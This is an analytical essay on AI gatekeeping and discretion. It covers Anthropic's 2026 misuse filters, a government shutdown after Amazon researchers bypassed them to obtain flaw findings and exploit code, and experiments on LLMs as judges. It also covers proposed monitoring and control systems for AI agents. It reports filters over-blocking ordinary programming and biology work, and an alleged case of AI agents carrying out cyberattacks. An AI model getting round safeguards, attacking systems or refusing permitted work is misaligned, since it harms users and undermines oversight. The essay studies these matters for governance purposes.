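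The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Users who see every block can reword a request until it passes, so engineers have to make the filter block a wider range of requests to stop them. When blocks are hidden, users don't know when to try again, and the filter can stay close to the requests it is meant to catch. Anthropic told Goldman that users might experience more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Making the blocks visible would therefore affect some programmers whose requests the hidden filter would have left alone.

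But people can't tell when a hidden filter has made a mistake. A student whose harmless project triggers it doesn't know to complain, so Anthropic doesn't get the kind of reports it relies on to improve its other filters, and outsiders can't check its claim that there were very few false positives. Anthropic's argument for hiding the filter would also have applied more strongly to biology, where a successful attacker could kill people, yet it had made the biology filter visible from the start. The company was right to reverse the policy, even if that meant more mistakes, because a person who sees a mistaken block can at least ask someone else.

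Critics also doubted the motive. In the revised system card, Anthropic says it fears speeding up rival developers who might not have adequate safeguards, and that its terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. It refers to the original limits as "competitive use safeguards" in one section heading. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said it also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. These reasons may all be sincere, but they would justify different rules. A concern about foreign adversaries gives no reason to restrict an American university, and the people affected can't tell from a list of forbidden topics which reason applies to them.

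### The order of 12 June

Two days after that reversal, at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the American government to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The department relied on export controls, the rules that limit which goods and technologies may go to foreigners.

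Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check the nationality of people who use AI.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filters. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

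If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to force a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

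The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained with the government's involvement. The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests in routine programming. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, published by it-daily, reported complaints on Reddit that the filters were stopping ordinary software work. These complaints are consistent with Anthropic's account but do not establish how common the problem was.

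Anthropic announced several commitments at the same time. It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work towards a voluntary industry standard. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had already cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of these commitments it made to get the model back.

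The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. With a published scale, both sides could have argued in June about more than the government's impression of one report, though the companies being judged would still have written most of the standard.

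Unlike Tornado Cash, Fable 5 ran on computers controlled by one company, which could shut it down worldwide in an evening. This central control makes a faulty filter much easier to repair than a faulty smart contract. But it also let one department, by sending a letter, cut off hundreds of millions of people, almost none of whom had anything to do with the Amazon report.

### Narrower filters

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had retrained the biology classifier under a rewritten constitution, and that in tests this had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret a blood test or study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained of little use for professional biology.

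The 85 per cent figure reflects two changes. Staff had altered the rules to permit more harmless requests, and the classifier had become better at recognising them. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the model's successor, later applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Unlike a fall in mistaken fallbacks, a fall in all biology fallbacks could include dangerous requests that now get through. Anthropic says its tests showed that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it gave no figure for those the classifier missed.

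In a system this big, mistakes still affect many people even after a large improvement. In the invented example above, if Anthropic cut every kind of mistake by 85 per cent, the filters would still wrongly interrupt 15,000 sessions a day.

The September release also made the cybersecurity filters intervene less often, by about 60 per cent per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This was partly because Anthropic now let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. In June, less than three months earlier, the Amazon researchers' technique for getting the model to find such flaws had led to a worldwide shutdown. The new rules permitted most of what the researchers had obtained with it.

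That shows how quickly the rules about what work is permitted can change. In July the filter blocked a security researcher's request that Anthropic would have allowed in September. The change doesn't prove the June order was wrong, because officials may have had evidence they did not publish, and one of the Amazon results did include an exploit.

### Exceptions for verified professionals

No filter can settle every case from the request alone because, as with fair use, the answer also depends on who is asking and why. Scientists have to grow a dangerous virus to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom. A defender testing a company's network may ask the same question as an attacker.

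Anthropic's answer is to verify people and give them looser filters. It already did this for cybersecurity work on weaker models before Fable 5. A July version of its rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, distinguishes activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from those with legitimate uses. Verification lifts blocks only for the second group. Anthropic acknowledged there that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form.

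Since October the scheme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws. Individuals can apply for it with a passport or similar document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. They must show evidence such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

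| Tier | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | None |

Anthropic set up a similar programme for biologists in partnership with the government. It lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research, and had enrolled its first participants by September.

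In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares verification to the checks that banks make on their customers. A bank confirms who its customers are, learns what is normal for each account and looks more closely at risky activity. The comparison is a good one, but banks carry out these checks under laws that regulators enforce, whereas Anthropic can set and change its own conditions.

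Some of those conditions exclude people for reasons they can do little about. According to an earlier October version of the page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and whether someone could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but an honest security firm in a country with an intrusive government could fail the test, as could a skilled researcher who prefers to stay anonymous.

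Applicants who fail may try again after seven days. Anthropic also reserves the right to reduce or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Someone who asks the Copyright Office for an exemption waits far longer, but gets a public hearing and published reasons. Anthropic's scheme is much better for a hospital that needs help this week, but it makes it harder to find out whether the company treats similar applicants alike.

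Identity has also begun to affect people who never apply. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on the later Opus 5 models partly by considering "account trust signals". The same question may then be treated differently depending on which account sends it. That could spare many honest users, as a police officer might spare a driver with a clean record, but they have no published list of signals to check. Experiments could test how fairly a learned system can exercise this kind of discretion.

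### Who could change the rules

Anthropic made all of the 2026 revisions, but it responded to some groups faster than others. AI researchers with large online followings got the hidden limits removed in a day. The government got a new classifier in less than three weeks. People with ordinary questions about health and biology waited two months for theirs to reach Fable 5, although the company had known before the launch that its filter would block nearly all of those questions.

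Part of the difference was technical, because Anthropic could quickly extend an existing notice and fallback to AI researchers, whereas the biology filter needed new rules, training data and tests. Two months is also fast by the standards of government. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and Michigan's claimants waited much longer for compensation. A company that hears complaints every day and wants to keep its customers has good reasons to correct its mistakes.

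Those reasons are weaker when the person affected is not an important customer, or when a correction helps users but displeases the government. After 30 June, an engineer who found that Fable 5 blocked more of her routine work could complain to Anthropic. But Anthropic had tightened the filter to deal with a bypass that worried the Commerce Department, and the department had no public procedure for hearing her complaint. Lessig's concern about governments that regulate through private code fits this episode well, except that Anthropic told the public what had happened.

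Anthropic itself wants legislation. On 30 November, its chief executive proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), based on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on the pace of development. These measures mainly address dangerous models. A law could also require companies to publish their filters' error rates and hear appeals from people they wrongly block, but his five principles include neither requirement.

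The same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed training its next model. People can still use the models it has already released.

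In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice. It released Fable 5 early and accepted that its crude biology filter would burden biologists, rather than hold the model back for weeks or months to refine the filter. Under the November pause, everyone waits for the next model, including people whose work no filter would have affected. Whether the pause is the better choice depends on how much the new model would help people and how dangerous it would be if misused, and Anthropic has most of the evidence on both.

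## Experiments on whether AI bends rules as human judges do

Grimmelmann claimed that software applies only rules, and applies them without leniency, before AI models could read vague legal standards. Models that can read such standards might still never bend them, and researchers have begun to test this by giving models cases that earlier researchers had given to judges.

Officials bend rules in at least three ways. They interpret a rule when they decide what it covers, as the West Point students did when they counted a minute of speeding as one offence or dozens. They excuse a breach when they agree that a driver broke the speed limit but let him off, perhaps because his wife was in labour. They can also refuse to enforce a rule at all, as a police officer might refuse to enforce a segregation law. In practice these powers overlap, because a judge who wants to excuse someone can say that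 the rule never covered him.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 American federal judges. The judges had an hour to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had sent supplies to forces that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

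Spamann and Klöhn varied the description of the convicted officer and the precedent given to the judges. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Half the judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that did. The precedents were not binding, but they were relevant to the legal question, unlike the officer's later conduct.

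Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times in each of the four combinations. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was Horvat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Overall, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, whereas GPT-4o treated the two men much the same, as did 91 law students who had done the exercise in another study. Lawyers call this kind of rule-following formalism, and they use the term realism when judges also respond to fairness, policy or their own values.

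GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal, so its decisions were not perfectly formalist. Posner and Saran suspect that it was biased towards agreeing with the lower court.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. They then gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat a companion, in which five fictional judges write conflicting opinions. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction, but when told to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

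One prompt, which asked for a legal scholar's view of the trial court's decision, did make the defendant's character affect the model's answers. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards deciding as the human judges did. But they report that with this prompt the model endorsed the sympathetic man's conviction more often, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

They reran the experiment on six other models. Five, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, resembled the students more than the judges; OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the exception. A few runs did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the relevant details because its limited capacity forced them to summarise some documents. That explanation is doubtful, since those details were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

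The human results are also shaky because each combination had only about eight judges. The judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. Three judges' decisions contradicted their own written reasons.

### A car accident under two kinds of law

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), by the same researchers, used a more ordinary dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman badly injured in a car crash had sued the friend who was driving, and a court had valued her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. The judges had to decide only which state's law applied.

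In some versions the case was in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. In others it was in South Dakota, which has a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They always put the accident in one state and the two homes in the other, so the rule and the standard gave opposite answers. They also varied which person deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

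GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on either.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that matched the expected answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
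| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges did better than their overall score suggests. Only 13 of them got the Wyoming version, and 10 of those gave the expected answer. Under South Dakota's vaguer standard, 22 of 48 did. So 26 of the 29 supposed errors came under that standard, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt that it has only one right answer. The legal materials also told judges to consider where the injury happened. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the rented car and the medical treatment were all there, which is a reasonable reading of "most significant relationship".

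Some of the 26 were plain mistakes. In 14, the judge used where the two people lived by the time of the trial instead of where they lived at the time of the accident, as the law requires. Other decisions may have been acts of mercy. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the expected answers required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suspect that judges disliked leaving a disfigured woman with a third of her damages, though the sample is too small to confirm this. Two judges broke the Wyoming rule in her favour, both relying on a public policy exception. They were formally interpreting the law, but the effect was much like excusing someone from it.

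These results contradict half of the older argument. GPT-5 applied a standard written in ordinary language and explained its decisions clearly, which Grimmelmann thought software could not do. But South Dakota's standard worked like a rule when GPT-5 applied it, because the model gave the same answer every time to a question on which experienced judges disagreed.

Posner is not sure that this makes the model a better judge. In an April 2026 lecture at his university, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students may be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's manners even though they lack experience in many things that judges do. A judge who is harsher on a man for ridiculing the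 tribunal may be biased, like a police officer who reduces the fine only for drivers she likes.

### How much depends on the model

Posner and Saran summarise three findings from *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, a paper by the law professor Jonathan Choi. Models' answers can change with the wording of the question, and different models often disagree. Running one model 200 times doesn't produce 200 independent opinions the way asking 200 judges would.

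To check the effect of wording, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and told it which facts the researchers had varied. It still gave the expected answer every time. They accept Choi's point about repeated runs, and say they wanted to measure one model's average response, not to simulate a crowd of judges.

Their own results support his point that models disagree. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the shared home state in every case, even in Wyoming, where the rule plainly required the law of the place of the accident. GPT-5, from the same company, gave the opposite answer in every Wyoming case. If a court relied on such a system, updating the model could change the outcome of its cases.

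Choi's criticism and GPT-5's perfect score are therefore compatible, because a model can be very consistent on one dispute when given all the relevant law, even if models in general are unreliable. Posner and Saran also cite tests by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal questions when asked them repeatedly. The newest models in Posner and Saran's two studies date from 2025, so their results may not hold for later models such as Fable 5.

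### Law or justice, but seldom both

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is the closest test of whether models excuse people. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Each experiment used short invented cases in which following a rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular circumstances.

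People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Prompts about sympathy and requests to predict a judge's decision made the models somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people. They also varied much less than people from one decision to the next.

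These models did badly at what an official does when she excuses a driver for speeding in an emergency. She still thinks the limit matters, and would fine the same driver on an ordinary day, but she gives the emergency more weight. A general instruction to be fair might make a model abandon the rule altogether. If the designer listed the exceptions instead, the model would excuse only the emergencies that somebody had foreseen.

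Models may do better with a standard that depends on what ordinary people think. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, tested whether models can predict how people judge reasonableness, which much of accident law depends on, and found that some can. But predicting a common opinion is different from deciding that one person deserves an exception to a clear rule.

In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, researchers with no stake in the result supplied the facts. But someone who asks an AI gatekeeper for an exception supplies the facts himself, and he may be lying. A gatekeeper that readily excused people would be easy to exploit, so some of the rigidity in these experiments might be useful in that role.

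None of these experiments measured whether an AI would refuse to enforce a rule. GPT-5's instructions required it to answer "Kansas" or "Nebraska", and the only options in the war-crimes appeal were to uphold or reverse the conviction. A judge who found the damages cap intolerable could choose Nebraska, but could not withdraw or resign, as a real judge can. The results give little idea of what a model would do if a government told it to enforce segregation. Custers's examples suggest that the power to refuse matters most in such cases.

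### Discretion in the training data

People also exercise discretion earlier, when they train a model. Developers often show annotators, who may be people or other AI models, two answers to a request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted chance that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer. That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when the gap is 2. Finally, the developers train the main model to write answers that score well.

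A score doesn't show why an annotator preferred an answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about feeling tired. One answer lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, another sends the person to a doctor, and a third says to relax and sleep. An annotator who cares most about accuracy may prefer a different answer from one who wants to reduce the patient's anxiety, even though the two annotators accept both principles.

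They use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators have in making such choices. To measure it, they determine which of two answers better follows each principle, then compare the results with the annotator's choice. Discretion is necessary when the principles conflict or don't determine which answer is better. Over many pairs, an annotator's choices show which principles they prioritize. If the principles agree on one answer and the annotator picks the other, the researchers treat the choice as arbitrary.

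The study applied this method to two public collections of human safety judgments, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. Annotators had wide discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on these judgments could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but using a reward model to train a language model further did not reliably pass those priorities on. Three widely used models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the principles quite differently from the annotators.

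That difference is not necessarily a fault in the models, because they shouldn't copy arbitrary choices. Whether a choice counts as arbitrary also depends on the researchers' list of principles. An annotator who seemed to ignore every principle on the list may have followed a sensible one that was missing, or may have been tired. The method measures how people and models interpret and rank principles, but it cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal to apply one from a careless click.

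Writing the principles down, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's filters, does not by itself settle which should take priority when they conflict. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an earlier method in which a model revised its answers using one written principle at a time, so the list alone gave no order of priority.

### Machines that can read the law

Some lawyers see a model's ability to read law as an opportunity. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, should have to obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders.

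Earlier scholars usually imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into formal code before a machine went into use, and had good reasons to doubt that this would work. Mark Chinen, for example, wrote in 2016 that "law cannot always be reduced to a set of rules of decision". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that programmers no longer need to do this translation, because today's models can read a statute directly and search for relevant cases. They expect future agents to follow changes in the law and consult lawyers on hard cases.

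GPT-5's performance in the car-accident case supports them, at least when someone supplies the relevant law. The formalism that bothers Posner also suits their purpose, because an agent that guards constitutional rights should not relax them for a likeable minister. Their great fear is a government staffed by "AI henchmen", their term for agents that would carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials. An agent that refused such orders would restore part of the protection that Lessig's missile crews provided.

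It would restore only part, because the agent would refuse only what the law forbids. An agent that understood Australian social security law should have declined to raise Robodebt's debts in 2015, but it would have raised them under the legal version of the scheme that Carney imagined.

The ability to read law does not remove the need for discretion. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey to which O'Keefe contributed, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write that designers must still decide which country's law applies, which areas of law the system should obey, how it should interpret them and how certain its compliance must be. They propose that models learn from lawyers' methods of interpretation, but they say that AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgments that some of those methods require.

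The model exercises the discretion that remains. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop gradually, through cases that other judges can review and correct, whereas a model can apply the same judgment across millions of interactions as soon as it is released. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 similar cases depend on an unclear phrase, and that 60 per cent of judges favour one reading. The courts will decide about 600 cases one way and 400 the other, and the disagreement gives an appeal court a reason to settle the question. A model that leans towards the majority reading could decide all 1,000 the same way, which would treat everyone equally but give no one reason to suspect that the question was close.

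Posner wants a person to decide such questions, or, as he put it, to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". According to the University of Chicago Law School, he also warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that these models are unreliable guides to what words mean because their developers' private interests shape them.

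Human judges can hide their reasons too. None of the 31 judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn could detect this only by changing the defendant and comparing results across judges. Researchers can run that kind of test on a model thousands of times at little cost, which they could never do with a judge. An agency could require such tests before it let a model decide cases, and repeat them after every update. The developer would have to give the agency access to the exact version in use, and the agency would have to know which facts to vary.

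## Proposed AI systems that would guard against other AI

An AI model acting as a judge can give different answers depending on how someone words the question or which version is running. Some engineers and lawyers therefore want to control AI agents with checks that rely as little as possible on a model's judgment. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 decide which requests the model may answer, whereas the proposed systems would examine the actions an agent is about to take, such as making a payment or starting a pump, and block forbidden ones.

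### Proving that an action is safe

The most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three parts. A world model and a safety specification describe, in mathematical terms, how an AI system's actions affect the world and which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

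In an invented example, an AI system controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute when the valve is open and cannot rise when it is shut. A gatekeeper reads the level once a minute and lets the AI open the valve for the next minute only if the level is 9.5 metres or lower. Water at 9.5 metres can reach at most 9.7 by the next reading, and at any higher reading the valve stays shut, so the level cannot rise. If the water starts at 9.7 metres or lower, it will therefore never go above 9.7, whatever commands the AI gives.

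A proof can show that the tank will not overflow under any possible sequence of commands, which testing could never establish. But the proof assumes that water enters only through the valve. If someone leaves a hatch open in a storm, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake.

Most real risks involve chance, so a specification may limit a probability instead. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a limit on how likely a harmful outcome is, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In symbols, the gatekeeper allows an action only if

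P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is the extra risk that somebody has decided to accept. Setting ε at one in a million for each action sounds strict. But if an agent takes a million independent actions that each carry this much extra risk, the chance that at least one of them causes harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. The designer has to limit the total risk over the system's whole period of use, and then divide it among the actions.

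Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an AI that nobody fully trusts can search for proofs while a small, well-tested program checks each step. As AI gets better at finding proofs, the remaining mistakes will mostly be in the specification and the world model, which is where Ammann wants people to concentrate their checking.

### What happened to Britain's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, tried to turn this idea into a working system. It committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, meant to show how to build a "gatekeeper" that could find and reduce the risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). ARIA wanted safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's founders also hoped to persuade governments and companies that powerful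 AI should operate only through such gatekeepers.

ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had meant to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine-learning parts. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. ARIA therefore cancelled the competition and spent the money on tools for writing and checking proofs.

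In May 2026 Ammann, the current director, gave a second reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, which would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An earlier American military programme had shown that such proofs can be useful, as its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew.

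A verified firewall would be valuable, but it is a much easier goal than the original gatekeeper. Engineers can state exactly which data a firewall should let through, and everything it needs to examine is already inside a computer. The gatekeeper would need a comparable description of how a conversation about virology might affect the world, and nobody has one.

The programme also includes research on who should choose the specification. This is Lessig's question about who writes the code, and a mathematical proof doesn't answer it. Ammann wants the people affected to be able to deliberate about which risks are acceptable, and asks how institutions can keep these systems accountable and open to challenge. Regulators would also need evidence that a proof applies to the program actually in use.

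### Coded law for every act

Other designers start with the law instead of a model of the world. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) wrote legal rules as pairs of conditions and consequences that a computer can apply directly. His main example is a robotic guard dog that operates under a contract written as code and can give the rule behind each action.

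Wiles also asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate four legal statements from English into this kind of code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but contained the wrong rule. Two imposed duties on the wrong people, although the comments in one of these described the right rule. Four statements are far too few to measure an error rate, and newer models would probably do better. But such mistakes are dangerous because programmers soon repair code that crashes, while code containing the wrong rule can run for years, as it did in Colorado's benefits system.

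*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A public register would link each AI agent to a person or company responsible for it. A separate component, called a legal interlock, would check each legally significant act against the relevant contracts and the law in force at that moment. It could allow the act, deny it, send it to a person for a decision, or pass it to another part of the system.

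Few laws exist as code. New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia have experimented with writing some rules as code, but mostly for tasks such as calculating tax or deciding who qualifies for a benefit. Where the law exists only in prose, AULA would have a language model compare the proposed action with the text, or refer the question to a person. A component that learns from past decisions could block an action or ask for another approval, but could never permit an action that the system had denied.

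O'Keefe and colleagues propose training agents themselves to obey the law. Blycha and colleagues consider this complementary to the interlock, because the interlock would need to block fewer actions by a law-abiding agent and could be placed where the agent cannot tamper with it.

AULA is still a design. The best evidence Blycha and colleagues offer comes from tests of a simpler system, in which Ben Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put a fixed layer of rules around ten language models that gave advice for government. The difference between the highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 percentage points without the layer to 21.9 with it, and every model became more accurate about what to refuse. An outside check may reduce the differences between models that troubled Choi. But the models only answered questions and took no actions, and language models had drafted and audited the test questions.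 The researchers also did not test what would happen when a rule expired or changed.

### Rules built into chips

An outside check on an AI agent doesn't work if the agent can switch it off. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Incidents like these are a reason to run the check on hardware that the agent doesn't control.

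The chipmaker NVIDIA announced such a design in September 2026. Its Sentry system monitors agents from a processor separate from the computer they run on. The company says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. Sentry enforces a technical boundary, and Blycha and colleagues want hardware to enforce legal rules as well. In their plan, a dedicated chip inside a robot or drone would hold the rules for that machine, and withdrawing the machine's permission would physically stop it. The chip would also keep the agent from copying the digital credential that proves its authority.

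A chip like this could stop the owner of a 3D printer from replacing its firmware. But it would enforce a badly drafted limit just as reliably as a good one, and it couldn't receive a correction while the machine was out of contact. Blycha and colleagues address the second problem by making the machine's permission expire at a set time, even if the machine is a drone that has lost its radio link.

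### A rule at a waterworks

Suppose a legislature decides that AI agents must not make public drinking water unsafe. Officials turn this into a rule that a program can apply by blocking any command from an AI agent that would set the chlorine dose above 4 milligrams per litre. (The rule and its figure are invented.) To write the rule, the officials had to decide what "unsafe" means. They chose to measure the dose at the pump, although the legislature cared about what people drink, and they set no minimum dose.

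One night a water main bursts and lets in dirty water. The engineer on duty shuts off the damaged section so that nobody can drink from it, and asks the plant's AI agent to disinfect it with 20 milligrams per litre. The pumps have no manual controls. The agent sends the command to the gatekeeper, which confirms the agent's identity and who is responsible for it. The gatekeeper finds the current version of the rule, compares 20 with the limit of 4 and denies the command. The pump does not start, and the gatekeeper records the time, the command and the version of the rule.

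The gatekeeper has applied the code correctly, but the engineer was not doing what the legislature wanted to prevent. In the logic Wiles uses, a rule that holds under a general condition also holds under any more specific one. A ban on doses above 4 milligrams therefore covers such doses in a pipe that nobody is using. Programmers can write exceptions, as Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski showed in 1986 when they turned the British Nationality Act into a program. But someone has to think of each exception beforehand.

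On another night, a man who has stolen the engineer's password tries to poison the town with an overdose of chlorine, but the rule blocks it. He then tells the agent to turn the chlorine off, and the gatekeeper allows this because zero is below the limit of 4. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, coded clauses don't constrain anything they omit.

### Override, expiry and amendment

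Of the three features a designer could add, only an override would help the engineer that night. If she could confirm the command herself, the pump would start within seconds, but the man with her password could also confirm commands. A safer override would require someone else's approval. AULA could require two organisations to separately approve an especially dangerous act, and each approval would cover only that exact act. The engineer would then wait perhaps twenty minutes, and the attacker would have to deceive two more people.

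The attacker could also send hundreds of requests and hope that a tired reviewer approves one. AULA would respond to so many requests by requiring a second approver or reducing what the agent may do. That protects the town from the overdose, but the attacker could then send enough false requests to slow down or block the engineer's genuine one.

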